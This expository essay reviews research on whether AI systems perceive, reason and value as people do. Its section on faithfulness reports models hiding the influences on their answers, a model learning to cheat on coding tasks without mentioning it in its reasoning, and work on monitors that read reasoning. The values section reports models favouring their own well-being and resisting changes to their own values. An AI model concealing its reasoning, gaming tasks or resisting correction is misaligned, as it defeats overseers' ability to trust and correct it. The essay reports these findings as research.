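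A high kappa isn't always good for the user either. In the first row of the table, the model is right whenever the two disagree, so the person has nothing to correct, and the ten items they both get wrong go unnoticed. When a system shares a person's mistakes, its failures are more familiar to her but harder for her to catch. In the last row, at least one of them is right on every item. Their different strengths mean that together they could do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. But the person can benefit only if she can tell which of them is right on the 30 items where they disagree.

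### Accuracy improved faster than the match in mistakes

In 2020, vision models' mistakes bore very little relation to people's. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with sixteen image classifiers on several kinds of altered picture. In one experiment, each picture had the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. Kappa, which here measures agreement beyond chance on which pictures were misclassified, averaged 0.33 between two people but only about 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard classifier. A model designed to imitate the primate visual system did no better, and AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.08.

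The classifiers were much more consistent with one another, even when their designs differed. Two of them had a kappa of 0.79, far higher than the usual figure for two people. They had all learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which suggests that the training data affected their mistakes more than the design did.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), a larger study a year later, had similar results. It tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures. On five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, the more accurate models also made more human-like mistakes. On the other twelve, where the best models were already more accurate than people, the more accurate models' mistakes were no more human-like than those of other models.

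Models trained on very large datasets generally came closer to people. The best was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions. But more data wasn't enough by itself, because another model trained on 300 million pictures was very accurate and still had a low error consistency with people. Retraining an ordinary classifier on labels produced by CLIP didn't improve robustness, and neither did combining an older network design with CLIP's training objective. CLIP's advantage seemed to come from the combination of its objective and its design.

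Some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from familiarity. Pictures from the web include plenty of blur and noise, so training on them exposes a model to many of the distortions that researchers use as tests. For a benchmark called *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers.

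The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 people, but the error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in 2021. Li and colleagues think that the models succeed by using different strategies from people, probably including background clues, such as a few patches of water that let a model recognise a boat behind a layer of stickers. The limit on kappa for very accurate models could also explain some of the low values, but not all of them, because less accurate models can score low too.

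### Human-like on one task and not another

Later general models have come closer to people, but unevenly. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, published in August 2026, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models. Fifteen were image encoders, which turn pictures into codes, and the rest were models that can answer questions about pictures in words, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The tests concerned Gestalt grouping, which is how people organise what they see into wholes, for example by completing a shape or treating dots of the same colour as a group. There were four tasks:

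- naming the object in a black silhouette, from a list of sixteen
- choosing the odd one out of three colours used in charts
- choosing the odd one out of three objects from THINGS
- counting the differently coloured groups of dots in a chart

The silhouettes were the only task for which the researchers could calculate both accuracy and error consistency. 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the human observers on this task, but only four of those 34 also reached the average error consistency between two people, a kappa of 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the human figure.

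Accuracy poorly predicted which models made human-like mistakes. In 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model had lower error consistency with people. SigLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and captions, was more accurate than people but shared relatively few of their errors. CLIP, which was trained in a broadly similar way, was about as accurate as people and came close to the human level of error consistency.

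The limit on kappa affects these results too. The observers were right on about 72% of the silhouettes. A model that was right on 90% could not have had a kappa above 0.44, even if all its errors were on pictures that every observer had missed. Any model above 90% would therefore have fallen short of the human level whatever its mistakes, so the four models that reached it must have been less accurate than that. Athreya and Malladi argue that kappa can vary freely at any given accuracy, which is roughly true for a model that is right 80% of the time but not for one that is nearly perfect.

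The human sample is also small. Athreya and Malladi used ten people's answers to 80 silhouettes from an earlier experiment. Those people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, whereas someone checking a program's work can look for as long as she likes and would probably make fewer mistakes, and perhaps different ones. Agreement between pairs of observers also varied widely, with kappas from 0.15 to 0.81, so a model that matches the group well may still match a particular user poorly.

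Different encoders did best on the other tasks. DINOv2, which was trained on pictures without labels or captions, was best at choosing the odd colour, agreeing with people on 70% of triplets, but it agreed with them on only 43% of object triplets. CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions, was best on objects, at 50%, but unremarkable on colours. This fits their training, since captions show which things people talk about in the same way, whereas pictures alone contain more information about how things look.

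Ten of the 23 commercial general models did better than CLIP on objects. None of seven smaller, openly available general models did better than a program that always answers "the first one", which scores 39% on this set because people's choices happened to fall unevenly across the three positions. Commercial models from a single company differed from one another on colours as widely as the encoders did.

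People and models also differed in counting. People start to struggle when a chart has more than about six to twelve colours, but no family of models showed this limit. A designer who asked a model whether a chart with fifteen colours was readable might therefore get a misleading answer, because the model may not struggle where her readers do.

A single score for how human-like a model is would hide differences between kinds of judgment. A model that is good at predicting whether people will recognise an icon, for example, may be bad at predicting whether they will confuse two lines on a graph. A company that wants to use a model in place of human readers would therefore have to test it on the kind of judgment it will make.

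### Similarity to what, and for what purpose

Measures of shared concepts assume that there is a fact about how similar two things are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that things can be alike in too many ways for there to be such a fact, and the psychologist Amos Tversky showed a few years later that people's judgments of similarity change with the context. For example, a lizard goes with a fern if the question is what to paint the same green.

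*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. An ordinary vision model chose the dog as the odd one out because the other two are vehicles. But when people judged the pictures in relation to a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe because the other two pictures contain animals.

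The researchers built a model that uses the extra picture to decide how much weight to give each feature when comparing the other three, so the deer increases the weight of animal features. This improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15% compared with a version that ignored context. It also helped models already trained with AligNet, so training on average human judgments had not solved the problem. One weakness is that the researchers constructed the triplets from a different task, in which people picked, from eight pictures, the two most similar to a central one, rather than from an odd-one-out test.

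Context matters for compatibility because a user nearly always has a purpose. A vet and a wallpaper designer could search the same collection for pictures similar to a lizard and want different results. A model with a good score on Levels might suit the vet but annoy the designer. Born and colleagues suggest that a system could do better by adjusting to the context, but it would first need information about what the user is trying to do.

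Most of these studies also compare models with an average over many people. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that concepts may differ between individuals and cultures, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that a group average may not represent any of its members. If half of a group sorts animals by where they live and the other half by what they eat, the average is a mixture that nobody uses. This matters less for everyday objects than for specialist concepts. A radiologist might want a system that groups scans as radiologists do, and 473 members of the public couldn't provide the data for it.

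### The same answers by a different route

Agreement on answers doesn't show that a model and a person reached them in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list. Quicksort picks one entry, moves smaller entries to one side of it and larger ones to the other, then repeats this within each side. Mergesort sorts small pieces of the list and combines them. Both methods always produce the same list, so comparing their outputs can't tell them apart.

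They therefore treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient sign of a shared strategy. But similar errors are not always necessary, because two people who use the same method and go wrong only when their attention slips at random will share no more errors than chance would predict. A low kappa is therefore good evidence of different strategies only if people agree with one another much more than they agree with the model. They did in 2020, when kappa was 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and the model.

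Similarity matrices describe a model's internals, but they don't settle the question either. Ramidi and Scharp discuss evidence that models trained separately on text, images and sound end up with similar structures. They think it goes too far to take this as a sign, as some researchers do, that the models have all discovered how the world is really organised, because the similarity could also come from the methods used to produce the codes, or from the fact that people made all the data. For example, people take many photographs of dogs on sofas and few of the undersides of sofas. A model could learn from that habit to group dogs with furniture, without having anything like a person's reasons for doing so.

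For some purposes, how a system reaches its result doesn't matter. A user who wants her photographs in the right folders can be satisfied with a program that puts them there, as long as it also works on the pictures she takes next year. The method matters more if she has to take over partway through. For example, Quicksort and Mergesort leave a list in quite different states when interrupted halfway, and she will have trouble finishing the job in the same way unless she knows which one the program was using.

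## Whether a system reasons as people do

A system and a person match in reasoning to the extent that they get from the facts to the answer by similar steps.

### The same answers from different rules

Suppose a triage nurse in an emergency department decides which of two patients a doctor should see first. She knows each patient's difficulty in breathing, scored from 0 to 3, and pain, scored from 0 to 10. If only one patient has a breathing score of 3, she puts that patient first. Otherwise she chooses the one in more pain. The hospital's AI system doubles the breathing score, adds the pain score and picks the higher total. (The rules and scores are invented.)

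| Patient A (breathing, pain) | Patient B (breathing, pain) | Nurse's choice | System's totals | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 1, 5 | A | 10 and 7 | A |
| 0, 8 | 1, 3 | A | 8 and 5 | A |
| 3, 2 | 3, 6 | B | 8 and 12 | B |
| 0, 6 | 2, 7 | B | 6 and 11 | B |
| 3, 2 | 0, 9 | **A** | 8 and 9 | **B** |

Someone who checked only the first four pairs would conclude that the system triages the way the nurse does. In the fifth pair, it sends the doctor to the patient in severe pain instead of the one who can barely breathe.

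The developers could correct the system's choice on the fifth pair by tripling the breathing score instead of doubling it. The system would then agree with the nurse on all five pairs, but it still wouldn't follow her rule. If one patient scores 2 for breathing and 3 for pain, and another scores 0 and 8, the new totals are 9 and 8, so the system chooses the first patient while the nurse chooses the second. As with the physician's five-year rule for kidneys, no set of weights reproduces the nurse's rule on every pair.

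The nurse and the system match at one level of reasoning, the facts they use. They combine those facts differently, because enough pain can outweigh any breathing score in the system's total but not in her rule. They also differ in order. The nurse looks at breathing first and doesn't need the pain scores in the first and last pairs, whereas the system always needs all four numbers. The last level is the exact rule. A colleague who, unlike the nurse, treated a breathing score of 2 as urgent would match her at the other three levels but still disagree with her about some patients.

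All of this concerns the algorithmic level, the middle of three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the computational level as the problem a brain solves, the algorithmic level as the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level as how its physical parts carry out the procedure. The nurse and the system work on the same problem with very different hardware. A user who wants to predict or continue the system's work mostly needs to know about its procedure.

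### The rules people use

Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers who model people's choices as weighted sums seldom test whether people decide that way. Participants in the kidney interviews often used thresholds, and their reasons show why a weighted sum describes their decisions poorly. One counted dependents only as "some" or "none", because she could not bring herself to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. Several ignored differences they considered small, such as two years on the waiting list. Others gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways, so its importance depended on the rest of the case.

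Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent such habits. It first learns from a person's choices how she processes each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less weight to further increases. It then combines the processed features into a decision.

The researchers first tested the two-stage model on simulated decision-makers whose rules they knew. One of these compared two patients, giving each a point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years. Its choices included random noise, so it chose a patient who led by one point about 84% of the time. The two-stage model predicted 76% of its choices, and a standard model that adds up weighted features predicted 74%. Only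 the two-stage model revealed the thresholds for dependents and waiting time.

With real people, accuracy was even less help in choosing between the two models. Both averaged 90% in a study of 15 people, and they scored 90% and 89% in a study of 40. These choices therefore fit a threshold account about as well as a weighted sum, and the interviews are better evidence for thresholds. For one participant, the two-stage model suggested that years of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependents. That rule is plausible, but nobody could check it because the participant's true rule was unknown, unlike the rules in the simulation.

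A system can also lose the structure of a person's reasoning even when she states it outright. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who usually prefers cheap hotels but would pay more for one with verified reviews. Existing systems often record both preferences correctly but store them separately, losing the condition that connects them. The researchers' system draws such connections as an editable graph and asks what would change if a condition were different.

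### How researchers trace reasoning

People's choices alone seldom show which rule they followed, so psychologists also use several other kinds of evidence. Keswani and colleagues suggest adapting these to measure how closely an AI system's reasoning matches its user's. Each may give only partial evidence of how the nurse reasons.

| Measure | What it could show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
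| Self-report | She says that she checks breathing first | Influences she is unaware of, and reasons she thinks of afterwards |
| Think-aloud record, in which she talks while deciding | She mentions breathing before pain | Steps too quick or automatic to put into words |
| Information board, which hides each fact until she uncovers it | She often leaves the pain scores covered | What she does with a fact once she has seen it |
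| Eye-tracking | She looks at the breathing scores first | Whether she uses a number she has looked at |
| Response times | She decides faster when breathing settles the matter | Which of several processes took the time |
| Cases that change one feature | Extra pain changes nothing if only one patient has a breathing score of 3 | The order of her steps, and effects that need two changes at once |

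Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect, but they can mislead. At the end of the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies. Many said they came closest to assigning weights to features and comparing the totals, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. The reasons they had given for particular decisions revealed more about how they reasoned.

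In a 1977 demonstration, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. Self-reports can still be useful. A nurse who checks breathing first probably knows that she does, because she does it deliberately and may have learned it as a rule. But a system designed to copy her stated reasons could leave out an influence she never noticed, and that omission might be an improvement.

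Most of these measures have a rough counterpart for AI. A language model can write out its reasoning, which resembles thinking aloud, and researchers can count its words where they would time a person. Changing one feature at a time works the same way for both. A researcher can show the nurse and the system the same two patients, raise one patient's pain score and see whether each changes its choice. The test cases must be chosen carefully, because a test that never included a breathing score of 3 would miss the nurse's most important rule.

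### A language model trained on people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to build one model that could predict people's choices in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They then created the model, Centaur, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict those choices.

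The researchers tested Centaur on participants it had not learned from. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person chose. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the person's choice. The original Llama averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur did better than these specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

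Centaur also predicted people's choices in experiments that differed from its training data. When researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialised model scored 0.61 (lower is better). Centaur also predicted people's responses in logical reasoning experiments better than Llama did, although its training data included no logic experiments.

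Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. A statistical model that used this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% when it used Llama's. This measure normally includes stable differences between groups in the data, such as some people being slower than others, so the improvement over Llama is more informative than the 87%.

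Researchers can use the spaceship experiment, known as the two-step task, to distinguish two ways of reasoning. One ship usually flies to the red planet and the other to the blue planet, but each occasionally goes to the other planet. Suppose a player takes the ship that usually flies to the red planet, lands on the blue planet and finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the same ship again. One who thinks about the routes will switch ships, because the other ship is more likely to reach the blue planet. Some people play the first way, some the second and some in between. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, its simulated players varied in the same way.

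The researchers also used Centaur to look for a simpler account of how people choose between two products that four experts have rated. An AI-generated theory held that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices this theory got wrong, in which people followed a reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. After the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with an average of the two strategies, the simple model fitted the choices as well as Centaur. They concluded that people combine simple heuristics rather than add up weighted ratings.

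That conclusion is less certain than the model's fit to people's choices. The paper represents both heuristics as sets of weights, with 1, 1, 1 and 1 for counting and 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for following the best expert. The average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum, so if the final model averages the two heuristics' scores, it predicts the same choices as a single sum of the ratings that uses the averaged weights. The result would then show which weights describe people's choices, but not whether people use two heuristics or one sum.

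### What Centaur's critics dispute

Few critics deny that Centaur predicts choices well. The dispute is about why it does. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether it understands the experiments' instructions. In one test, which Live Science covered, they replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A". A model that followed the instruction would always choose A, but Centaur kept predicting the answers people gave in the original experiment.

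A shortcut could explain this. Centaur normally sees a participant's earlier choices, and people often repeat themselves, so it could predict well without understanding the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises the same concern. But the instruction test is not entirely fair if those earlier choices remain in the prompt, because a participant who has just chosen B three times is evidently not following the instruction, and predicting another B would be sensible.

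Other tests found that Centaur has abilities no person has. In the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers's team says Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. The model could reportedly repeat as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks even basic human limits, and that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it.

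Predicting someone's next choice is easier than simulating a whole session. To predict the next choice, the model is given what the person really did at every earlier step. In a simulation it has only its own earlier choices, so small departures from human behaviour can build up. Binz and colleagues ran simulations with Centaur in three kinds of experiment and found human-like patterns. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) repeated this kind of test on other tasks and found that Centaur's behaviour systematically diverged from people's. This matters to a designer testing a product on simulated users, because she would have no real choices with which to correct the simulation.

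Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to ever inferring a human process from human-like choices. They call this the ascription fallacy and compare it to explaining an aeroplane's flight by how birds fly. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task, without training them on it, and some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Models without Centaur's special training could also predict people's brain activity well, which weakens another argument that Centaur resembles people. A good fit is therefore too easy to achieve to be strong evidence that Centaur reasons as people do, though these results don't prove that it reasons differently.

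Centaur could still help researchers find theories to test on people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, and Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each. The researchers tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people and report that such theories can generalise to humans. This use doesn't require Centaur to reason like a person, because the human data can expose a bad theory.

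### Time, spoken thoughts and concepts

Many recent language models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and developers train them to do so by rewarding correct answers. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the length of these steps with the time people took on the same problems. The seven kinds of task included arithmetic, logic and puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that transforms a coloured grid. Within a task, the models generally wrote more on the problems that took people longer. The tasks also ranked similarly for models and people, with arithmetic among the least demanding and the grid puzzles the most.

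This is evidence that the same problems are hard for people and models, which could help a user guess when a model needs checking. It is weaker evidence of a shared method, because a long multiplication takes more steps than a short one by almost any procedure. Response times are more useful for identifying the method when two methods predict different patterns. For example, the nurse should be faster when breathing alone decides the answer, while a system that always adds four numbers should take the same time on every pair.

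Later in 2025, Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues compared the content of the steps. They labelled elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking one's progress, in more than 170,000 written traces from 17 models and in 54 records of people thinking aloud. People more often organised a problem into nested parts and checked their progress. The models more often moved straight from one step to the next, especially on problems without a clear structure. The human sample was very small, and developers have released many new models since. Think-aloud records also leave out what the speaker doesn't say, so some of the differences may reflect what people and models express rather than how they reason.

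Differences in concepts can lead to differences in reasoning. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models' representations of about a thousand everyday items with classic data on how people categorise them. The models formed broad categories much like people's, but they poorly captured how typical people consider each item to be of its category. People consider robins more typical birds than penguins, so they are more willing to conclude that other birds carry a disease if they hear that robins carry it than if they hear that penguins do.

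Shani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of compression. Treating robins and penguins simply as birds takes less information than storing how they differ, but loses detail. By the study's measure, the models compressed the items more efficiently than people did. The researchers suggest that people keep the extra detail because it helps them adapt to different situations. But the study examined the models' internal codes, and a model may use knowledge about penguins in conversation that this comparison doesn't detect.

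### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, so comparing that writing with a person's reasoning may not show whether the two reason alike. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked new questions. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it. Only one of 426 explanations for such answers mentioned the pattern. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave reasons that left out the effect of position.

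Models trained to reason at length are better at reporting what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A person reading the other explanations would have thought the model had worked out the answer from the question.

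A model's written steps are only part of its computation. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to add and to write the kind of explanation people write separately, and nothing in its training required the two to agree.

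Training can make stated reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning sometimes included plans to cheat on a programming task. When they penalised such thoughts during training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer who rewards a system for reasoning that looks human could have the same problem, because the model can make its written reasoning look human while still making decisions the same way as before.

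How often explanations are unfaithful depends on the test. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. If a model answers yes to both and gives reasons each time, its reasons fail to support at least one of the answers. The team found clear patterns of such contradictions in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These rates are much lower than one might expect from the hint experiments, partly because the test detects only contradictions.

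Written reasoning is also more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the task. A hint gives the answer away, so the model can use it without writing anything down. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models harder tasks that required them to write out several steps. The models then had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to monitor. But in 2026, Keswani and colleagues still considered it uncertain whether anyone can fully assess how faithful such reasoning is.

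This limits any measure of reasoning match that relies on reading a model's explanations. Suppose the hospital replaces its scoring system with a language model that writes "breathing comes first" before every decision. The nurse would probably recognise her own rule, and a researcher comparing the model's words with her think-aloud record would find a close match. But the model could still be letting severe pain outweigh breathing. The researcher could test this by using the stated rule to predict the model's choices on new pairs, including some like the fifth in the table. A wrong prediction would show that the explanation was incomplete or false. Correct predictions would make the rule safer to rely on for similar patients, even if the model reached its choices in some other way.

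## Whether a system shares people's values

A woman might ask a chatbot whether to cut her working hours and care for her ageing father at home, or to pay for a place in a care home. Its advice will depend on how it weighs his wishes, her career and the family's savings. Researchers could study this in three ways. They could ask it how much adult children owe their parents, which would reveal its stated values. They could make it choose between two outcomes in an invented dilemma, which would reveal its chosen values. Or they could study what it writes when people bring it real problems, which would reveal its enacted values. The three can differ, as when a man tells a pollster that family comes first but rarely visits his mother.

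The result also depends on whose values researchers compare the system's with. The woman may feel less obliged to her father than most members of her church feel to theirs, and they may feel more obliged than most people in the country. Her first answer may change after a month of talking to her brother. Value compatibility depends on the answer she would stand by on reflection, but most studies compare systems with groups or countries, partly because pollsters have already collected the data.

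### Opinion surveys

The usual way to measure stated values is to give a model the questions from an opinion poll. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked panels of Americans. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it, both in the whole public and in 60 demographic groups. The score for one question is:

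score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, leaving out refusals. To find the distance, we add up the shares from the first answer onwards, for the people and for the model, and sum the gaps between these running totals. Suppose a poll asks how much responsibility adult children have to care for their parents at home:

| | A great deal | Some | None | Running totals | Distance | Score |
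|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.60, 0.90 | | |
| Model A | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.95, 1.00 | 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 | 0.775 |
| Model B | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.27 + 0.23 = 0.50 | 0.75 |

(The last running total is always 1, so it adds nothing to the distance.)

The two models get nearly the same score for opposite faults. Model A almost always gives the majority's answer and never gives the answer that a tenth of people would choose. Model B gives that minority answer as often as the majority's. A developer who saw only the scores would not know whether to make either model's answers more varied or less varied.

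Running totals reflect the order of the answers. If everyone had said "a great deal", a model that always said "some" would score 0.5 and one that always said "none" would score 0. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a different score for its test, GlobalOpinionQA. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two sets and ignores the order of the answers. With base-2 logarithms, Model A scores 0.61 and Model B 0.72, so the choice of measure also affects which fault looks worse.

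The first results are now mainly of historical interest. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and found that each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. OpenAI's models fine-tuned on human feedback were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The newest, text-davinci-003, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, an extreme form of Model A's fault. All nine models matched people aged 65 or over poorly, and OpenAI had reported that almost none of the people who rated answers for an earlier model were in that age group.

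Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers closest to Russians' answers. They became closest when the model was asked how a Russian would answer, but partly because it exaggerated Russians' views. It gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians had chosen.

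Later models also give survey answers that depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions with data from 15 countries. Changes such as reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted a model's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries. The researchers also prompted the models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with an optimised prompt, the models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another.

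That last comparison may be too strict a test for the models. National figures are averages over many people, and averages tend to lie near the middle of a scale and therefore near one another. A Brazilian who strongly agrees with a statement could easily be further from Brazil's average than France's average is. Wording and order also affect people's answers to polls. Even so, a claim that a model shares a country's values is unsupported if reversing the list of answers would make the model match a different country.

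### Values inferred from choices

A poll answer says little about what a system would give up for the things it rates highly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this with forced choices. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and each model had to pick the one it preferred. The researchers then gave every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses it:

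chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next. Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted a set of utilities better than those of smaller models did. Haphazard choices would not fit any set well. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. Some were values no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it ranked its own well-being above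 that of a middle-class American.

The ten-to-one rate comes from a curve fitted on the assumption that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Suppose a model's utility for saving N lives is ln N, plus 2.3 if the people are Japanese. One Japanese life is then worth ten American ones, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If the utility were 3 ln N with the same bonus, one Japanese life would be worth only about two American ones. So an extreme exchange rate can mean either that nationality strongly affects a model's choices or that the number of lives hardly affects them.

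Khan and colleagues challenged the result more directly by letting GPT-4o express no preference, which it did for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, it again favoured some countries over others. They took this as evidence that the method produced the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright, and they regard the forced choices as better evidence. Either result could matter to a user, depending on the task. A hospital that has to decide where to send its only ambulance would want to know how a model chooses when it cannot stay neutral, whereas someone discussing foreign aid with a chatbot is more likely to get the neutral answer.

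### How far the choices hold together

If the inferred utilities belong to the model itself, they should stay much the same across tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, by presenting the same choices both as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

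The broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or design above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. The same was true for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other settings.

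Trhlik and colleagues also compared these shifts with ordinary noise, using a second set of questions, such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for varying the randomness of the output. Every model leaned further towards richer countries on the bare question than it did on average, so the bare question was not a neutral baseline either.

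It is less clear that the models' values changed. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would choose, and Trhlik and colleagues say they did not separate the two explanations. If the woman with the ageing father gets different advice when she asks for help with a post than with a letter, which explanation is right hardly matters to her, though it matters more to a developer who wants to fix the problem.

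A stricter test is whether a model responds sensibly when an option gets better. A model that prefers a clinic open one day a week over a new park should choose a clinic open five days a week over the park at least as often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. For each pairing of an outcome with an alternative, a model passed if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

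GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time when it answered immediately and 58.6% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply grow with size. The test is demanding because a small dip at any of the seven steps counts as a failure. GPT-5.5 was also used to help judge which version of an outcome was better, although people reviewed the versions too. Even so, a utility fitted to the original 500 outcomes could be a poor guide to what a model will choose when someone improves an outcome.

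### Moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas are closer to the problems people bring to a chatbot than forced choices between outcomes such as parrots and property rights, and researchers can give the same dilemmas to people. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When acting would break a moral rule but do more good, the models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did.

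Most of the models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model with a strong enough bias would say no if the woman asked whether to keep her father at home, and also if she asked whether to move him. It could therefore agree with people fairly often and still be unhelpful to her, because its answer would depend on how she worded the question. Cheung and colleagues found signs that the biases came from fine-tuning the models as chatbots.

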